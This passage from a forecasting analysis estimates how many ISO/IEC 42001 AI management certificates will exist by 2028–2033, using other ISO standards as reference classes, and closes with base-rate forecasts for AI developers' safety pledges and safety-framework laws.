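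The AI standard had no forerunner, so the right-hand column is a fairer comparison for the three largest standards. ISO's first survey found 27,816 quality certificates in January 1993, more than thirteen years after the British standard appeared, so the number at ten years must have been lower. Using the right-hand figures for these three standards lowers the average to 4,700 and narrows the range to between 400 and 55,000. The average may still be slightly too high, because business continuity and sustainable events also had British forerunners.

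### Adjusting for the present count and the pool of holders

Two estimates use what is already known about ISO/IEC 42001.

The first extends the present count. Between 350 and 1,200 certificates probably existed in mid-2026, and the geometric mean of those two numbers is about 650. From a similar level in early 2003, information security certificates grew by at least 71% a year until 2007. Anti-bribery certificates grew by 69% a year from 2020 to 2022, then by 30% a year. Business continuity has lately grown by about 20% a year. Applying 70%, 30% and 20% in turn gives:

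- end of 2028: 650 × 1.7^2.5 ≈ 2,400
- end of 2030: 2,400 × 1.3² ≈ 4,100
- end of 2033: 4,100 × 1.2³ ≈ 7,200

(The steps carry unrounded figures.) These rates may be too high, since they come from standards that did grow. Certificates for business partnerships fell.

The second estimate starts from organisations with an information security certificate, which are the most likely customers for the AI standard. GlobalSTD counts 96,709 such certificates at the end of 2024. Growth of 10% a year, somewhat below the recent rate, would bring the total to about 228,000 by the end of 2033. The business continuity standard, which many of the same firms use, had 4.5% as many certificates as information security when it was ten years old. The same share would give the AI standard about 10,200 certificates by then.

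The geometric mean of 7,200 and 10,200 is about 8,500. The last step is to choose ρ, and two thirds seems reasonable, because forecasts of certificate counts have a poor record but a present count and a list of likely customers are informative. Kahneman and Tversky's formula, applied to logarithms, then moves 8,500 a third of the way towards the class average of 4,700 and gives 7,000. The choice makes little difference, because every possible ρ gives a number between 4,700 and 8,500.

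The growth path ends close to the same number, so its figures for 2028 and 2030 can serve as the medians for those years.

A shortage of auditors does not lower these medians. Italy had 32 accredited certifiers and 11,099 certified sites for information security in July 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Accredia*. That is about 350 sites per certifier, or 190 certificates at the worldwide ratio of sites to certificates. At this rate, 13 certifiers could handle the median for 2028 and 38 could handle the median for 2033. In Japan, ISMS-AC had accredited only two certifiers for AI by June 2026, but another 25 already work under its other schemes. Some shortage has probably held down the present count, so growth could speed up slightly as the shortage eases. A shortage could still limit growth at the upper end of the 2033 range, which would need about 310 certifiers.

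### How wide the range should be

The calculation can go wrong in two main ways. The starting count could be too high or too low by a factor of about 2, and average growth could be off by a factor of about 1.28 a year. For 2033, this second error means average growth of anything from 8% to 76% a year, which covers all the growth rates above except the decline in partnership certificates. If the two errors are independent, the median should be divided and multiplied by:

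F = exp(√((ln 2)² + (t × ln 1.28)²))

Here t is the number of years after mid-2026. F is 2.5 for the end of 2028, 3.7 for 2030 and 7.2 for 2033. The range for 2033 is therefore about 1,000 to 51,000, before allowing for the objections below.

Even a range this wide rules out some plans. A government that expected 100,000 certified organisations by 2033 would be counting on something with less than a one-in-ten chance. A certifier that trained enough auditors for 20,000 certificates by 2028 would probably have far too many auditors.

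On the median path, there will be about 850 certificates at the end of 2026. ISO's survey count for that date, which should be published in autumn 2027, will test this forecast. A count above 1,700 or below 425 would mean that the starting count was badly wrong, and all three forecasts would need recalculating.

### Three possible conditions

The main forecast averages over three scenarios. The percentages in the table are judgements of how likely each scenario is to best describe the years to 2033.

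| | Chance | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | End of 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 55% | 2,400 (950–6,100) | 3,700 (1,000–14,000) | 6,000 (830–43,000) |
| Purchasing requirements | 20% | 2,800 (1,100–7,100) | 8,000 (2,200–30,000) | 19,000 (2,600–140,000) |
| European standard favoured | 25% | 2,100 (830–5,300) | 3,000 (810–11,000) | 4,300 (600–31,000) |

The first row assumes that the standard keeps spreading as it does now, mainly among firms that want to reassure customers.

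The second row assumes that public buyers in several large economies require a certificate from about 2029, and that the requirement covers 100,000 suppliers. American carmakers' demands raised the certified share of their suppliers by about 13 percentage points, and the same increase here would add 13,000 certificates. About a third of these would be issued by the end of 2030, since Ford's suppliers responded within a few years but Cyber Essentials, the British scheme, took a decade to grow large. The number of suppliers is a guess, and with 300,000 the median forecast for 2033 would be 45,000 certificates.

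The third row concerns EN 18286, the European standard for quality management under the AI Act. Europe had 37% of ISO 9001 certificates in 2017. If it would otherwise have the same share of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and three quarters of those European firms adopt only EN 18286, then ISO/IEC 42001 loses 28% of its forecast holders, falling from 6,000 to 4,300. The loss is smaller in earlier years because the duties for high-risk AI only begin in December 2027.

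The clearest sign of a move to the second row would be published tender rules requiring a certificate from a set date in at least three of the ten largest economies. Guidance that only permits officials to ask for a certificate wouldn't be enough. If the rules accepted a signed statement instead, as GM did from its suppliers, the forecast should stay close to the first row.

The forecast should move to the third row only if the European Commission formally recognises EN 18286 as a harmonised standard and large buyers begin to accept it without the ISO certificate. Recognition alone could leave demand for that certificate unchanged. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards, though small vendors may struggle to pay for two. Compliance vendors' claims are a poor guide to this shift. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, calls ISO/IEC 42001 "the leading candidate" for the European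 legal role that EN 18286 was written to fill.

### Market forecasts and earlier arguments from ISO

Published forecasts in this field mostly predict revenue. Dialectica's *The Market for AI Governance and ISO 42001 Adoption* predicts that spending on AI governance will rise from $198 million in 2024 to $6.63 billion in 2034. It gives the growth rate as 49% a year, but those two amounts imply 42%. The training company NovelVista expects $1.51 billion by 2031, while Dialectica's two amounts imply about $2.3 billion for that year.

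The median forecast for certificates implies average growth of 37% a year from mid-2026 to the end of 2033, which is between the two market forecasts. This is weak support for the forecast, because market revenue includes software and advice that firms can buy without getting certified, and the companies that publish market forecasts often sell to the same market.

MarketsandMarkets' *Management System Certification Market worth $66.78 billion by 2032* (2026) forecasts that certification as a whole will grow by an average of 4.7% a year, from $50.78 billion in 2026. The total number of certificates in the ISO Survey grew slightly faster, by about 6% a year, from 1.5 million in 2012 to 3.28 million in 2025. However, dividing $50.78 billion by 3.28 million certificates gives more than $15,000 per certificate per year, well above the prices that certifiers quote for most firms. The market estimate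 must either cover far more than accredited ISO audits or be too high.

Researchers used ISO as a precedent for AI governance before an AI management standard existed. Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that international standards could spread safe practices even among countries and companies that distrust one another. Trade rules encourage governments to base their regulations on such standards, and customers can require suppliers abroad to meet them. Cihon urged AI developers to help write the standards.

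*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) was more cautious, drawing on management research to warn that certificates can become largely symbolic. The AI schemes that existed or had been proposed at the time certified systems, people or organisations. None certified the management of a process, which ISO/IEC 42001 now does.

Neither paper predicted a number of certificates. The history of older standards supports Cihon's claim that certification spreads through trade ties, but standards usually took a decade or more to become common, and most never did. His argument also depends on rivals following the same rules during research and development, but many early certificates cover only a few products or an internal tool.

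### Objections to using the old standards

**AI changes faster than ISO revises its standards.** In September 2026, ISO published the first full revision of ISO 9001 in a decade, according to ANSI's *First Full Revision of ISO 9001 in a Decade Now Available* (2026). If the AI standard kept the same schedule, its first edition would still be in force in 2033. By then, buyers might consider it obsolete and ask for technical tests instead.

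ISO/IEC 42001 contains no tests that could go out of date, and its duties apply to any model. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues recommended this approach, with lasting criteria for governance and technical criteria that change more often. ISO 9001 also remained the most widely held standard throughout the decade it went without a full revision. Obsolescence is still a risk, so the forecast allows for it to halve the 2033 count.

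**AI tools cut the cost of compliance paperwork.** A language model can draft policies, risk registers and much of the evidence an auditor asks to see. If preparation is half the cost of certification and AI halves that part, the total falls by a quarter. If demand rises in inverse proportion to cost, there would be a third more certificates.

The saving is limited because certifiers base the length of an AI audit partly on the number of staff involved, so better documents do not shorten it much. Easier paperwork could also make a certificate worth less to buyers, because a firm could document a convincing management system that nobody uses. The number of certificates would probably rise, but the share of superficial adopters could rise too.

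**A major incident or a new law could break the trend.** Incidents have had less effect on adoption than one might expect. Business continuity certificates rose by 45% between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic, and by 44% in the following two years. Laws that offer money can increase adoption much more. Italy's gender-equality certificate, which lowers employers' social security contributions, had spread to about 48,000 sites by mid-2026. An AI law with a similar reward could easily double the 2033 forecast, and allowing for this mostly raises the top of the range.

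**The most serious objection is that the choice of reference class determines the forecast.** The choice clearly matters, but the medians it produces are all well inside the range. A forecaster who used only quality, environment and information security would start from about 23,000 certificates, even after correcting for their forerunners, while one who used the other five standards would start from 1,800. After the adjustment for present evidence, the estimates become 12,000 and 5,100. Adding four obscure standards that never entered the survey, with 150 certificates each, would give 4,800.

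The next table shows the effect of each objection on the forecast for 2033.

| | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Before any objection | 7,000 | 1,000–51,000 |
| Standard becomes obsolete | 7,000 | 900–51,000 |
| Cheaper paperwork | 7,000 | 1,000–52,000 |
| Incident or new law | 7,000 | 1,000–57,000 |
| These three allowances together | 7,000 | 900–58,000 |
| Only the three famous standards | 12,000 | 1,700–87,000 |
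| Only the five others | 5,100 | 700–37,000 |

Allowing for the first three objections widens the range only a little, because it was already very wide and independent errors partly cancel. A narrow starting range would have needed much more widening. The forecasts for 2028 and 2030 include proportionately smaller allowances.

**A few developers carry most of the extreme risk.** This objection doesn't change the certificate forecast, since twenty developers are only 0.3% of 7,000 holders. But if certificates tripled while the largest developers weakened their safety measures, the danger could still grow, so those developers' promises need a separate forecast.

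### Safety commitments

Four past pledges form a small reference class for forecasting changes in the number of signatories. Between the first count and the latest, the White House list grew by a factor of 2.3, the Hiroshima list by 2.7 and the Seoul list by 1.25, while the EU list shrank by a fifth. The geometric mean of these changes is a 1.6-fold increase.

The base rates imply that the Paris Call, which nine or ten companies signed in November 2026, will have about 15 company signatories at the end of 2028, with an 80% range of 7 to 31. The Seoul list will probably still have 20 or 21 names, with a range of 18 to 28, because governments have added none since early 2025. A new summit with its own pledge would attract signatures that might otherwise have gone to these two.

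Survival is harder to forecast. With so few cases, Laplace's rule of succession is a sensible starting point. If s out of n earlier promises were kept, the estimated chance that the next one will be kept is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After four failures in a row, the estimate is therefore 1/6 rather than zero.

| Promise | Kept so far | Chance for the next similar promise |
|---|---|---|
| Pause alone near a danger limit | 0 of 4 | 17% |
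| Publish a safety framework | 12 of 20 | 59% |
| File another Hiroshima report | 10 of 13 | 73% |

The figure for pauses is probably too low, because developers that change their policies together count as fewer than four independent cases. Counting them as one case would raise the chance to 33%. These four are also the large developers, whose competitors are closest behind. A smaller company might find its promise easier to keep because nobody has tested it yet. A reasonable forecast is a 15% to 35% chance that a new promise to pause unilaterally will last two and a half years without being weakened.

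Safety frameworks have become legal requirements faster. Between the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the end of 2026, the EU, California and New York adopted rules that require developers of the most advanced models to write them. That is a little more than one jurisdiction a year. At the same pace, about five jurisdictions will have such rules by the end of 2028 (80% range 3 to 8) and about eight by the end of 2030 (80% range 3 to 13).

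If a federal law in the United States replaced the state laws, it could reduce the number of laws while extending the duty to more developers. The number of developers covered is therefore a better measure, and most of the largest are already covered.

Existing laws mainly make the easier promises legally binding, and developers still set most of their own limits. No jurisdiction has passed a law requiring every developer to stop at a fixed danger limit, whatever its competitors do. Such a law would be a much larger step, and there is perhaps a one in ten chance that any of the ten largest economies will have one in force by the end of 2030.
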